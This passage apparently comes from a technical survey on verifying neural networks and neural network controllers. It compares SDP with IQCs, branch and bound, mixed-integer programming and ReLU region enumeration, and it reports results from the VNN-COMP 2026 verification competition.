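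In one example, eight neurons divide a square into 16 regions, ten of which contain violations. Yarbrough and colleagues repeatedly add such counterexamples to the training data and retrain V until no violations remain. Their program enumerates regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, but they prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. The number of regions depends heavily on the number of state variables. One layer of 100 ReLUs can divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, but a six-dimensional space into about 1.3 billion.

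All three methods can prove stability for unlimited time if we supply a Lyapunov function and use them to check that it decreases. The proof covers only a bounded set of states, which trajectories must not be able to leave. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, can also prove stability this way. The SMT solver dReal doesn't directly support matrix inequalities, so *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025) rewrites these inequalities as ordinary algebraic conditions.

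| Method | Inputs or states covered | Unlimited time | Errors in the plant model | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP with IQCs | All, or an ellipsoid | Yes | Yes, including unknown dynamics and delays | About 3,000 neurons in full, 250,000 with closed-form approximations |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | One bounded region | With a Lyapunov function | If bounded variables can describe them | 138 million parameters for an image classifier |
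| Mixed-integer programming | One bounded region | With a Lyapunov function | If linear constraints can describe them | Two layers of 100 ReLUs in the earlier DeepSDP comparison |
| Enumeration of ReLU regions | One bounded region | With a Lyapunov function | Not in Hyperlyve's basic test | Limited mainly by the number of regions |

The sizes are for different properties, so they don't rank the methods.

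### The 2026 verification competition

The 138-million-parameter network comes from an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them by combining bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, which tracks sets of possible values through the network, came third by score.

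None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions semidefinite programming, so no entrant appears to rely on it. The format favours other methods. Most problems require checking whether a property holds for every input in a bounded region, usually with a time limit of seconds or minutes. An IQC certificate can cover all inputs or unknown dynamics, but this earns no extra points.

One benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, does concern control. A neural network controls a simulated quadrotor in two dimensions, and each of the 80 problems asks whether the Lyapunov conditions hold on a ring of states c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither produced a proof. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies only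 to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

The competition also shows that verifiers still return wrong results. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. The α,β-CROWN error was on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from the usual attacks.

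Rounding also complicates the judging. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output missed the required value by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the result couldn't disprove another tool's claim. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that others can check. An IQC certificate is already such a proof, but a branch-and-bound run has to record how it settled every case to provide one.

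### Combining IQCs with branch and bound

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses quadratic constraints only for the unknown parts of a system, such as actuator error, which need a description of this kind. Known functions, such as an activation or a sine, don't need to be approximated by a quadratic constraint if branch and bound can handle them directly.

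Suppose the actuator adds an unknown error q to the command u, with |q| ≤ 0.25|u| at every instant. We can write q = 0.25su, where s is between −1 and 1, and treat s as one more input. Then α,β-CROWN checks that, for every state in the region and every s, the next state stays in the region and V does not increase by more than the property allows. The condition on V covers gain bounds as well as stability.

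They tested this on a torque-limited pendulum and a recurrent controller with eight ReLUs. The table lists the certified area, in units of angle times angular speed, and the total time for each test.

| Method | Gain bound: area | Time | Uncertain actuator: area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Branch and bound, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
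| With V trained further | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| With controller and V trained further | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

Most of the gain comes from treating the known nonlinearities exactly. The comparison puts the matrix method at some disadvantage because V was fixed. Searching for the P that gives the largest region, as in the earlier method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak, might have narrowed the gap.

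The branch-and-bound proof also leaves out a ball of radius about 0.03 around the equilibrium, where the quantities it compares are too close to zero. For stability, a matrix inequality could fill this gap if its certified ellipsoid contains the ball. The method doesn't yet handle constraints with memory, such as those for delays, and Junnarkar and colleagues leave the extension to IQCs for future work. The thesis *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers* also seeks less conservative tests, but does so by generalising IQCs to polynomial constraints. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using the verifier for control.

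Lipschitz bounds can also make branch and bound faster. Entesari and Fazlyab bound a smooth network near an input using its value and derivatives at that input, and limits on how fast these can change. For tanh on inputs within 0.1 of 1, a Lipschitz constant alone gives an upper bound of 0.862. Adding the slope gives 0.807, and adding the curvature gives 0.804, while the true maximum is 0.800. Halving the region halves the error term in the first bound but divides the error term in the last by eight, so branch and bound may need fewer splits with the last bound.

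Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, apply a similar idea to control. They train V and the controller with layers that have a fixed Lipschitz bound, such as sandwich layers, and use this bound to limit V's higher derivatives. A branch-and-bound program then checks that V decreases despite any disturbance below a known limit. If the disturbance persists, the proof shows only that the state ends up near the equilibrium. They tested the method on six simulated systems, including a quadrotor and a robot arm.

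The last table suggests where to start for common questions.

| Question | Method to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the network over all inputs? | LipSDP or a layer-by-layer version | The bound may be loose |
| Can a small change alter the label of this image? | Bound propagation with branch and bound | Needs a new run for each image |
| Can small changes alter the labels of many images? | One Lipschitz bound, compared with each margin | Certifies fewer images unless training controlled the bound |
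| What is the exact maximum output of a small ReLU network? | Mixed-integer programming | Time can grow exponentially |
| Does a recurrent network stay stable for unlimited time? | IQCs with dynamic multipliers | Large networks need too much memory |
| Is a control loop stable despite delays or unmodelled dynamics? | IQCs | Certified regions may be small |
| From which states does a loop with a known plant settle? | A trained Lyapunov function with branch and bound, or enumeration for a ReLU one | Practical only for a few state variables |
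| The same, but with an unknown actuator gain? | Branch and bound, with a quadratic constraint for the gain | Slow, and needs a separate proof near the equilibrium |
| Does a robustness certificate hold for the float32 network? | Murray's check with a rounding allowance | Covers feedforward networks whose activations add no rounding, such as ReLU |
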